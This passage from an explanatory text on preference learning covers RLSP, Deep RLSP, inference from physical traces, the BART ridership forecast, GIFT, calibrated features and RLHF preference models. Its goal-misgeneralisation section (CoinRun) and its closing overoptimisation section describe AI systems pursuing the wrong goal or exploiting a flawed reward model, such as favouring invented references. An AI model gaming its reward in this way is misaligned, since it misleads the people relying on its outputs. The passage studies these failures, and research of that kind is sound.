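The second test adds a toy train, which moves along its track whatever anyone does. The robot penalized for change immediately breaks the train to keep it in one place. RLSP infers that the train shouldn't be broken, but puts no weight on its position, because no preference about the position helps to explain the observed state.

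In the apple test, the robot has no explicit task. It sees two apples in a basket that was empty earlier, infers that the person wants apples there, and picks more, which neither penalty can give it a reason to do.

In the battery test, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The train is still running, and one of the two original spare batteries is gone. With partial instructions, the robot is told only about the door. Both penalties count putting a battery in the train as damage, so a robot using either one lets the train run down, but the RLSP robot delivers the battery.

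RLSP fails the last test because the robot's route goes near the vase but the person's never did. This is the case where the posterior stays at one half. The penalties protect the vase because they don't depend on evidence that somebody wants it. Leaving things alone therefore seems a useful default for whatever the past doesn't cover, though it would have to give way to evidence for a change.

Some of the weights that RLSP learned were wrong, but this didn't affect its score in the tests, which all took place in the room the robot had observed, under the same dynamics. It gave a small positive reward to standing on carpets, because the person's likely routes crossed them. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because someone who wanted to use them up would leave the room in nearly the same state as someone who wanted to keep the train running. In a house where the train ran on mains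 power, a robot with this reward might use up the batteries for no reason. The ambiguity between rewards that fit the past is therefore at least as serious when the robot sees only the state left behind as when it can watch the person's actions.

### Wrong assumptions about the past

In those tests, the robot knew the person's starting state. Shah and colleagues repeated them with a robot that treated every starting state as equally likely. This robot inferred a smaller penalty for breaking the vase, because in many of the added histories the person never had a chance to break it. It no longer inferred that she liked carpets, because she might not have crossed one.

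The robot also stopped breaking the far-away vase. As far as the robot knows, the person might have started at the purple door. Her shortest route from there would have gone over the vase, so its survival now counts as evidence that she cared about it. The result is better, but it comes from histories that didn't happen. In another room, the same inference could just as easily have led the robot to protect something that nobody wanted.

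The robot can also be wrong about how long the person has been there. If Ana had five chances to break the vase but the robot counts only one, it puts the probability that she cares at 2/3. If it counts ten, the probability becomes 1024/1025. Overestimating the time makes the robot more careful, which usually does little harm.

The effect is the opposite for things the person worked to bring about. If she picked two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples, but if she had 100 time steps and picked only two, she can't have cared much. Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the assumed $T$. When $T$ was too large, RLSP still learned what to avoid but did worse on the apples. It also did badly on the batteries, because the only history that fits is one in which she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward explains that. When $T$ was too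 small, the robot stayed uncertain and its performance fell towards that of a robot with only its instructions. Shah and colleagues warn that the errors could be worse in real life, where people make long plans and the robot may see the result of only part of one.

A messy room is also difficult, because its owner may not mind mess or may be too busy to tidy, and RLSP will not infer a wish for cleanliness from it. If the owner then asks the robot to clean, the instruction conflicts with the inferred reward. RLSP adds the two, with a weight that the designer has to choose. Shah and Krasheninnikov would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask.

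### Conditions that nobody produced

Shah and colleagues use the oxygen in the atmosphere to show a limit of their method, RLSP. People want enough oxygen to breathe and need it to live, but human effort didn't put it there, so it would be there whatever they wanted. Its presence is equally likely under every reward function, so RLSP learns nothing from it about people's preferences.

They consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially larger one for more capable AI systems. It can still arise in the home. Ana may love the morning light in her new kitchen, but she did nothing to produce it, so the robot can't infer from the state of the room that she will mind if it stacks her empty boxes against the window.

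The opposite error occurs when somebody else produced the state. On the day Ana moves in, the boxes in her hall are wherever the removal firm found it convenient to leave them. A robot that assumes Ana put them there will infer that she wants them there. RLSP assumes that one person is responsible for the state of the whole room, which is untrue of most homes even when nobody is moving house.

### Deep RLSP

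RLSP needs a list of every state, the exact dynamics and hand-written features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these requirements in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples likely histories instead of summing over all of them.

A simulation normally runs forwards. Deep RLSP trains two neural networks to run it backwards. One of them, the *inverse policy*, guesses which action the person took to arrive in a given state. The other, the *inverse dynamics model*, guesses the state that the action started from. Alternating between them produces a history that ends in the observed state. Each update of the reward then takes three steps:

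1. Run backwards from the observed state and add up the features along the way.
2. From the earlier state this reaches, run forwards with a policy trained on the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Change the reward weights in proportion to the first total minus the second.

Suppose the current reward favours broken vases and the observed vase is intact. The backward run contains an intact vase, because it has to end in the observed state. The forward run has no such constraint, so the policy breaks the vase. The update lowers the reward for a broken vase and raises it for an intact one. Updates stop when the person's inferred past behaviour matches what someone with the current reward would do.

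The features come from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress each state into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the state from them. It trains on recordings of the environment, which can come from random actions and need no human input. The algorithm can't learn its features from the observed state itself, Lindner and colleagues explain, because one state contains so little information that the learner could assign a reward of 1 to exactly that state and 0 to every other.

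Deep RLSP learns from data how to step backwards in time, but it uses an existing simulator to step forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting reward and policy worked inside that model but failed in the actual environment. This is a serious limitation for a robot in Ana's kitchen, because nobody has a simulator of that kitchen.

The researchers first tried the method in the RLSP gridworlds, where it behaved like the original, including in learning nothing about the far-away vase. Those runs kept the hand-written features, because a door in a gridworld is only a location and nothing about it would make an autoencoder single it out. The larger tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The researchers trained a policy on the true reward, took a few states from its runs, and gave the learner only those. One comparison method,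 GAIL, which imitates behaviour adversarially, was also given the action and the next state. Another did not simulate the past and rewarded the robot for being in states whose features resembled those of the observed states.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
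| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

*Average true reward after learning from a single state; the three learners' results average three runs.*

Deep RLSP learned something useful from one state in each of the four tasks, but the much simpler similarity rule did better in three of them. A single state of a running robot includes its joint speeds, so it already specifies most of the task, and simulating the past adds little.

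Deep RLSP had a larger advantage over the similarity rule for skills that are hard to describe with a reward. Given one state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance on that leg and move slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell over. The similarity rule didn't produce anything similar. A leaping skill needed 50 states for a close match, perhaps because a robot in mid-air could have reached that position in many ways. These skills had no true reward, so the researchers judged them by watching videos.

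For these skills, the policy that Deep RLSP trained while learning the reward was much better than a policy optimised more thoroughly for the final reward. With the more optimised policy, the cheetah jumped erratically or did forward flips. Lindner and colleagues conclude that these rewards produce good behaviour only under weak optimisation. This is discouraging for transfer, because a robot in a new environment can't reuse the old policy and has to plan again from the reward.

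Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, also had to keep the simulated past short because small errors in the backward models accumulate. Runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results than runs of up to 10. The "human" and the robot had the same body in these experiments, so the robot could copy the inferred policy directly. They note that this won't be true in a realistic application, and they don't expect their simple ways of learning the models to work for real robots.

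### How people read physical traces

People make these inferences easily. We can learn a good deal about someone from the chewed pencil and half-finished crossword on their empty desk. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) observes that theories of how we understand each other usually start instead from people's appearance and behaviour.

Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, tested how precise such inferences are. They showed 40 people plans of 23 small rooms, each with up to three doors, three corners that a visitor might be heading for, and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants judged which corner the visitor wanted and, in rooms with more than one door, which door the visitor had used.

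The researchers' model has much the same structure as RLSP. For a door $d$ and a goal $g$, the likelihood of the scene $s$ is

$$\ell(s \mid d, g) = \sum_{t} p(s \mid t)\, p(t \mid d, g),$$

where $t$ is a path through the room. Efficient paths are more probable, and the visitor could have dropped the crumbs anywhere along the way. A path of four squares that passes through the crumbs therefore explains them twice as well as a path of eight.

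The model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgements, including in cases where the participants were unsure. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner, reached 0.49, even though the researchers had trained it on the participants' answers. In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The doors and goals of these paths correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements. This fits the idea that people work out what happened before they decide what somebody wanted.

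A third experiment is relevant to homes with more than one resident. Forty new participants saw rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.76 (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). So people do consider that several visitors may have produced a scene, which neither RLSP nor Deep RLSP can do, but it is less certain that the model describes how they do it.

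An absence of traces can also be evidence, as with the vase. If somebody lifts an upturned cup full of rice, some grains will probably remain on the table, whereas a cup holding a few large stones may leave nothing behind. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children consider such physical facts when they work out what someone did, even when the evidence is conspicuously missing.

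Chandra, Chen and colleagues made this calculation far more efficient in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023). The earlier approach generated complete paths and discarded those that missed the observed state, which could take more than 300,000 paths per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Their method starts from the observed state and traces paths backwards, much as computer graphics programs trace light from the camera back to a lamp. It produced results of similar quality with ten paths per goal.

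They also drop two of RLSP's assumptions. Their method allows for pasts of any length, so nobody has to choose $T$, and it doesn't assume that the person had finished. In one of their tests, the task is to guess what word somebody was spelling with letter blocks that they abandoned during a fire alarm. The model's answers agreed well with those of 200 participants across this and two other kinds of task. A robot that arrives while Ana is still unpacking faces the same kind of problem. Under RLSP's assumptions, a half-filled shelf is how she leaves things after pursuing her reward for $T$ steps, so the robot may infer that she hardly cares about filling it. Chandra and colleagues' method allows for the possibility that she is still filling it.

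As in Evans and colleagues' gridworld study, the agents are imaginary, so agreement with people doesn't show that the models are right. Lopez-Brau and colleagues also told participants that each visitor walks directly to one goal, which rules out most of what makes real traces confusing.

### Learning from arranged objects

A tidying robot can learn a user's preferences from how they have arranged objects, without simulating how the arrangement came about. *NeatNet*, the system in *My House, My Rules* (2021), represents each scene a user has arranged as a graph and compresses the scenes into a short description of that user's spatial preferences. It then uses the description to predict how the same user would arrange other scenes.

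Users scored its arrangements of a new scene at 9.65 on average. The next best method scored 6.94, a method based on a random user's preferences scored 5.88, and one that used average positions scored 2.17. Average positions did much worse than a random user's preferences, presumably because users want different things. If half the users put the mugs on the left and half on the right, the average leaves them in the middle, where nobody wants them.

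NeatNet gets much better evidence than RLSP does. Its users arranged the scenes themselves, so we know that the state was deliberate, who produced it, and that they had finished. A photograph of Ana's kitchen at six in the evening would show none of this. The tins on the counter are left over from the days when she was always in a hurry, but NeatNet would infer that she prefers them there.

### Preferences inside another agent

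An AI agent that has had to deal with a person may also contain information about what that person wants. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) looked for this information in the activations of an agent's neural network, the numbers the network computes internally as it chooses an action.

The agent earned reward by collecting apples in a small gridworld. If it took too many, a simulated human got angry and began to take them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but it lost reward for every step the fence was on. The best strategy was to switch the fence on just before the human became angry, so a successful agent had to track the human's mood, although it got no reward for pleasing the human.

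Wichers then trained classifiers on only 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was content. He measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random state in which the human is content higher than a random state in which the human isn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| The agent's activations | 0.93 |
| The single most informative activation | 0.88 |
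| An image of the environment | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| The compressed image from an autoencoder | 0.60 |

The agent in the fourth row is a control. It had also learned to process the images, but it did not need to account for the human's mood, and its activations were no better than the raw image. The advantage therefore seems to come from having to predict the human.

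The control also suggests that an agent's activations may represent only those human preferences that affect its own reward. Ana's dislike of clutter would appear in the activations if clutter made her switch the agent off, but perhaps not if she silently put up with it. Wichers proposes training the agent further with the extracted preferences as its new reward, then repeating the process, but he did not test this.

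A 2021 follow-up tested the idea in VizDoom, an environment based on the shooting game Doom. A monster stood in for the human, and the classifier had to tell whether the monster was attacking the agent or another character. With 50 labelled examples, methods that used what the agent had learned did no better than a classifier that looked only at the screen, and the team stopped the project. A reader commenting on the results suggested that the advantage may appear only for preferences of intermediate difficulty, and a member of the team agreed. The agent's activations add nothing if a preference is obvious from the screen, and the agent won't have learned the preference if it is too subtle.

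## New objects and options that the past data never covered

Ana's robot is stocking her new kitchen when it unpacks a pressure cooker from her sister. It has watched her put away stockpots, frying pans and a rice cooker, but never a pressure cooker. Even if the new kitchen had the same dynamics as the old one, the robot would still have to decide where she wants an object that isn't in its data.

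### Scoring a new option by its features

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(o) = \theta^\top f(o)$, the robot can score any new option $o$ whose features it can measure. Suppose Ana's past choices give the following difference in reward between keeping an item in the drawer by the hob and keeping it on the top shelf:

$$\Delta = 0.5 \times \text{weight in kg} + 0.4 \times \text{uses per week} - 2.$$

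A 5 kg stockpot that she uses twice a week has $\Delta = 1.3$, so under the Boltzmann model she would put it in the drawer 79% of the time. The pressure cooker weighs 4 kg, but she has never used it. If the robot enters zero uses, $\Delta$ is 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer either place. If it guesses that she will use the cooker three times a week, $\Delta$ is 1.2 and the model favours the drawer. So a feature that measures past behaviour helps little with a new object, because the robot has to predict the feature's value first.

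The method also assumes that the listed features cover everything Ana cares about in the new object. Unlike her other pans, a pressure cooker lets out jets of steam, and the formula has no weight for that.

### Forecasting riders for a railway that had not opened

Economists tested this approach on commuters in the 1970s, when San Francisco was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Planners mostly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. The economist Daniel McFadden explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002) that it was very hard to get a useful answer from such a model about a new kind of transport. He instead modelled each traveller's choice, surveyed people before the railway opened, and interviewed them again in 1975.

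By his account, the model forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and the actual share was 6.2%. The official forecast was about 15%. BART initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), about double the 131,400 who travelled.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes a model of how people choose to travel, fitted to data on 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The features included the cost relative to the person's wage and the minutes spent driving, riding, walking and waiting. An extra ten minutes of walking per round trip roughly halved the odds of someone choosing that way of travelling. Each way of travelling also had a constant to account for whatever the features left out.

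The researchers could calculate BART's travel times and costs, but they couldn't estimate its constants because nobody had yet had the chance to choose it. They used the bus constants instead, giving walking to a BART station the same constant as walking to a bus stop, and driving to a station the same constant as driving to a bus.

| Way of travelling | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast, without walking to BART | Actual, same basis |
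|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

*Percentage of commuters in the sample taken after BART opened.*

With every option included, the forecast for BART was nearly double actual use. The excess came from people walking to the station. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would do this, but only 0.6% did. When Train removed that option, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it, the forecast became almost exactly right.

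The shares McFadden reports match this second version on every line. His near-perfect figure therefore leaves out the option the model got most wrong, and Train could only leave it out in this way after seeing the results. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 635 commuters, about 43 of whom used BART. Sampling error alone would be about one percentage point, so a match to within a tenth of a point also involved some luck.

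Train looked for the cause by refitting the model to data from after the opening. He found no significant difference in how people valued a minute on a train and a minute on a bus, or a minute waiting for either. With so few BART riders, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the weights on familiar features carried over. However, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one borrowed from the bus. Something about that option put people off, and data on earlier ways of travelling could not have revealed it.

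### The red bus and the blue bus

Train also considered whether the choice formula itself was at fault. The formula is the Boltzmann model, which transport modellers call the multinomial logit model (TFResource, *The Multinomial Logit Model*). It keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options the same, whatever else is available. This property, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, makes it possible to add a new option to an old model.

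The formula can also give absurd answers. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so we would expect the car to keep 50% of the trips and each bus to get 25%. But the three options have equal values, so the formula gives each a third. It treats the blue bus as an entirely new alternative that draws as many trips from the car as from the red bus.

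A common remedy is to have the person choose between car and bus first, and give the buses a joint value:

$$V_{\text{bus}} = \mu \ln\left(e^{V_{\text{red}}/\mu} + e^{V_{\text{blue}}/\mu}\right).$$

$\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for options that are closer substitutes. If all the individual values are zero, the car's share is $1/(1 + 2^\mu)$, which is a third when $\mu = 1$ and approaches a half as $\mu$ approaches 0. But with only one bus, the formula reduces to $V_{\text{bus}} = V_{\text{red}}$ and $\mu$ disappears. A record from before the blue bus arrived therefore can't show how similar the commuter would find the two buses.

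The BART data included more than one kind of bus trip, so Train could try models of this two-step type. The original model overestimated the use of public transport by 37%, and the better of the two alternative models by 22%. Similarity between options accounts for part of the error, but the unfamiliar features of walking to BART still seem to contribute to it.

This problem can also affect a robot that only has to pick the best option. Adding a blue bus doesn't change the car's score, but the way the robot counts options can distort the scores it learns. Suppose Ana puts jars in the drawer half the time and on the shelf half the time, spread evenly over three positions, and the robot counts each shelf position as a separate option. Ana chooses the drawer three times as often as any one shelf position, so the robot infers that she values the drawer $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ more. In a kitchen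 with one drawer and a shelf with room for one jar, it would use the drawer every time, although she likes the two equally.

### Features that used to go together

Even with the right list of features and the right choice formula, the data may not determine the weights. Suppose the heavy things in Ana's old kitchen were exactly the things she cooked with. If "heavy" and "for cooking" each take the value 1 or 0, the reward for keeping a pan by the hob is $\theta_{\text{heavy}} + \theta_{\text{cooking}}$, and her choices determine only that sum, say 2.

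Now she buys a sewing machine, which is heavy, and a light wok. With weights of 2 and 0, the robot puts the sewing machine by the hob and has no reason to put the wok there. With weights of 0 and 2, it does the opposite. An algorithm that favours small weights will choose 1 and 1 and rate both objects as moderately suitable for the hob, even if Ana wants only one of them there. One light pan in the old kitchen would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

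Neural networks, which aren't given a list of features to inspect, have the same difficulty. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it typically ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin unless it was in the way.

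This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers had correctly specified the reward as reaching the coin, but in every training level, reaching the end earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of those levels made the failure much less common.

In a maze experiment from the same paper, the agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. When offered one object with the right colour and another with the right shape, it tended to choose the one with the right colour. The training data gave no reason to prefer either, so the tendency must have come from the network and how it learns. An IRL algorithm trained on a person's CoinRun play would likewise be unable to distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end of the level.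 Preference models can similarly pick up irrelevant cues from human comparisons.

### When a feature stops making sense

In CoinRun, "coin" and "right-hand end" are still clear after the change. Sometimes a change makes the feature itself unclear. Suppose Ana replaces her kettle with a tap that gives boiling water and keeps the old kettle in the living room as an ornament. The robot, which has a reward for mugs near the kettle, could now put them near the ornament, put them near the tap, or decide that "near the kettle" no longer refers to anything in her kitchen.

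Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the impossibility result on planners and rewards, calls this *model splintering* in a 2020 essay. A reward defined within one description of the world becomes ambiguous or meaningless when the world no longer fits that description. He argues that an AI system should detect this and extend its reward to the new situation while preserving the original purpose, which he calls *value extrapolation*. If several extensions are plausible, it should act conservatively or ask.

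To do this, a system needs a list of the plausible extensions. A designer could train several reward models that agree on all of Ana's past choices but disagree as much as possible about the new situation. One might reward mugs near the ornament and another mugs near boiling water. Their disagreement would warn the robot that her record doesn't settle the matter. (Inverse reward design uses a related idea to plan cautiously.)

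Past data can't show which extension is right when two features have always occurred together, as with Ben's tea and his left-hand button. The data can rule out extensions that fit badly, and an occasional exception can do so quickly, but choosing among the rest depends on something other than the data.

The list may also be incomplete. The BART forecast went wrong because the researchers' features left out whatever put people off walking to the station, not because they chose the wrong weight from several candidates. McFadden says forecasters have since learned to ask people more about what they would do in well-structured hypothetical situations, and that this helps a great deal in forecasting demand for innovative products. A robot that can't ask Ana about every new object might use general knowledge of what people tend to want, which a language model can easily supply.

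### GIFT: inferring the intent in words

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model in this way. In its example, a person demonstrates packing a paintbrush into a bag for an art class, and the robot later has to pack from a set of objects it has never seen. A system that compares appearances might choose a dish scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and one that compares words might choose a toothbrush. If the person meant to pack art supplies, the closest match is modelling clay.

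GIFT first learns a reward from demonstrations with maximum entropy IRL, using features such as the distance from the robot's hand to each object. It never retrains this reward. To apply it to new objects, the method makes three kinds of call to the language model GPT-4o:

1. The model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and describes what the person seems to want.
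2. It turns this into a question about objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
3. It matches each new object to one from the demonstrations, or labels it a distractor.

The robot then scores the new movement as if it involved the old object. If $\xi'$ is the new movement and $f_{\hat\omega}$ the matching under the inferred intent $\hat\omega$, the score is

$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')).$$

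Packing modelling clay gets the score for packing a paintbrush, with the positions of the robot and the objects left as they are.

The researchers simulated a robot arm on four tasks: carrying a mug while keeping liquid away from things water could damage, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and storing things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions with different intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The objects came from a pool of more than 50, and those used for testing never appeared in the demonstrations.

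The GIFT paper compared its method with matching objects by appearance, matching them by the similarity of their written descriptions, and asking the same language model to match them without first inferring an intent. It scored each method by how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two movements, over 250 pairs per scene, with ties counting as half. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two.

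The errors on deliberately confusing objects show where the advantage came from. Matching by appearance or wording placed a paper ring close to a diamond ring and a laptop far from it, though the intent was to store valuables. Even the best similarity cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, only traded one kind of error for another. The language model that was not given an intent often missed relevant objects, which suggests that the demonstrations added information that common sense alone did not provide.

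The researchers recreated two of the tasks with a real Franka robot arm and inferred the intents from its demonstrations. They sampled sets of four movements the arm could carry out, each handling a different unfamiliar object, and compared the scores. GIFT correctly favoured packing the modelling clay and storing an iPhone.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu also give a bound on how much the matching can distort a score. Let $K(s,s')$ be the similarity of two states under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1. If the reward of two states never differs by more than $L(1 - K(s,s'))$, for some constant $L$, then

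$$\big|\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R(\xi')\big| \;\leq\; L \sum_t \big(1 - K(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t),\, s'_t)\big).$$

For a movement of ten steps with a similarity of 0.95 at each step and $L = 2$, the scores can differ by at most 1.

Because $R$ is the learned reward on both sides, the bound only concerns closeness to that reward. Amin, Dennler and Bobu motivate their method by pointing out that the learned reward may give arbitrary values to unfamiliar objects, so staying close to it may not serve the person's preferences. For the bound to apply to what the person actually wants, two objects that the language model rates as similar would have to be about equally good to that person. The implemented similarity is either 0 or 1, so any accepted match gets a similarity of 1 and adds nothing to the bound, even if the match is wrong.

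The BART researchers also matched a new thing to a familiar one when they gave the railway the bus's constants. Their choice was sensible, but it overestimated the number of people walking to the station by a factor of twelve.

### Calibrated features: asking when something matters

A familiar object can need different treatment when circumstances change. Ana's robot can reach straight over the hob when it is off but has to keep its distance when it is on. A reward with a fixed weight on distance from the hob gets one of these cases wrong.

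Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, separate how much a person cares about safety from how much a feature affects safety in a given context. They replace each feature $\phi_i(s)$ with a *calibrated feature* $\phi_i'(s)$, which a small neural network computes from the original feature and the rest of the state. The reward is then

$$r(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi_i'(s).$$

Suppose distance from the hob runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 3. When the hob is hot, calibration might leave a distance of 0.2 unchanged, so moving there from a distance of 1 lowers the score by 2.4 points. When the hob is off, the calibrated feature should be 1 at every distance, so moving closer should not change the score. If Ana later decides that speed matters more than safety, only the weights have to change.

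The robot learns the calibrated features through *contextual feature queries*. It shows the person two states and asks in which one a particular feature is better respected, or whether they are equal. For distance from a laptop, a person would probably choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the keyboard. For distance from the hob, they would call two states equal if the hob is off in both. The learner treats the answers as Boltzmann choices, with the calibrated feature in place of the reward. In ordinary comparisons, the person says which state they prefer overall, so their answers mix the effect of context with the trade-offs between features.

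Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The block's weight, the cup's fullness, the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat varied. The comparison methods learned a shared representation from the preferences of 1, 10, 25 or 50 training tasks. On new rewards, calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy, and with 5 to 10 queries they were up to 15% more accurate.

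The tenfold saving doesn't include the queries needed to learn the features. Every method also got 100 preliminary queries when one feature depended on context, and 300 when all three did. The advantage was smaller with three, because the method had to divide its queries among them. The saving is therefore most useful to someone who will give the robot many tasks with the same contextual effects.

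Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. Each answered 100 queries per feature and rated features trained on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all three above the uncalibrated feature. The ratings improved significantly between 25 and 50 queries but levelled off after that. The participants' own judgements are the only available standard, because nobody else knows the correct answer.

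In the simulations, where the heat of the stove varied continuously, the learned feature failed to capture the method's motivating example, that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing the queries at random, which can leave important regions uncovered. The method also needs features that people can interpret, so it wouldn't discover that Ana is worried about steam unless someone had already listed steam as a feature.

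### Common sense and Ana's own reasons

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues get the missing information by asking the person how context matters, while GIFT uses a language model to identify the person's reason and judge which new objects it covers. GIFT therefore works only if the model's common sense matches that person's thinking.

The user study on calibrated features gives a rough idea of how often a common-sense answer would fit. For the distance between a utensil and a person, 6 of the 12 participants shared a general preference, and the other 6 described five variations of it. For distance from the stove, 7 shared a preference and 5 had their own variants. A language model that knew the most common preference would have matched about half of these people exactly. The true proportion could be quite different, because the study had only 12 participants and the researchers grouped them afterwards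 from their descriptions. The variations had much in common, so a typical preference might be a reasonable starting point, but it would need correcting for many people.

GIFT's experiments don't test this, because the researchers chose the intents themselves. Most people would recognise intents such as "pack art supplies" and "store valuables", and their categories have ordinary names. The check on the inferred intents was also easy to pass, since they only had to resemble the true intent more closely than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" did.

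The prompts also tell the model to give reasons that refer to categories of objects rather than particular ones. This makes the method generalise, but some preferences are about one object. If Ana keeps a cast-iron pan by the hob because it belonged to her grandmother, GIFT is likely to infer that she wants heavy cookware there and match the pressure cooker to the pan.

The researchers acknowledge that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or hold back when its confidence is low, and they suggest letting it ask the user. GIFT already uses its first prompt to get three possible motivations from the model, in order of likelihood, but it then combines them into a single matching. If it made a separate matching for each motivation, the robot could put the pressure cooker away when all three agreed and ask Ana when they didn't. This would still fail if the model missed Ana's actual reason all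 three times. For instance, she might have been frightened of pressure cookers ever since one burst in her mother's kitchen, and want this one out of the house.

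## Preference models trained on comparisons

A developer can show Ana two outputs of an AI system and ask which one she prefers, instead of inferring her wishes from where she keeps her pans. Comparing takes less skill than demonstrating, since someone who couldn't write a good summary can often tell which of two is better. A *preference model* learns from many such choices to predict new ones, and the developer can then train a system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. Developers widely use this procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), on language models.

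### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose Ana asks an assistant how to descale her kettle and gets two answers. The preference model gives each answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the scores into a probability that she prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

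This is the Boltzmann model of Ben's two buttons, with answers in place of drinks. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the person preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ is the other one.

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the model predicts that Ana will choose the first answer with probability 0.69. If she does, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If she chooses the second, the loss is 1.17 and the training step changes the scores more. As with Ben's drinks, her choice doesn't show whether either answer is good.

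The policy is the language model that writes the answers. The developer starts with a policy $\pi_0$ and looks for a new policy $\pi$ that scores high on average without moving too far from $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers. A simpler method, *best-of-$n$*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

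### Two kinds of distribution shift

A preference model can be applied to unfamiliar situations when users bring new prompts, new subjects or different tastes, or when optimisation produces outputs unlike any that people compared. The latter can happen even if the users and their prompts stay the same.

Developers usually test a preference model on comparisons held back from training. Like a test on withheld demonstrations from Ana's old kitchen, this gives only weak evidence about how the model will perform with new users or on optimised outputs. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a confident but invented reference, and the preference model scores such answers above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include one, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer, and it always picks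 one when it does.

### Overoptimisation

In *overoptimisation*, the preference model's score keeps rising while the outputs get worse by the standard that the score represents. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" preference model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and his co-authors trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves followed

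$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

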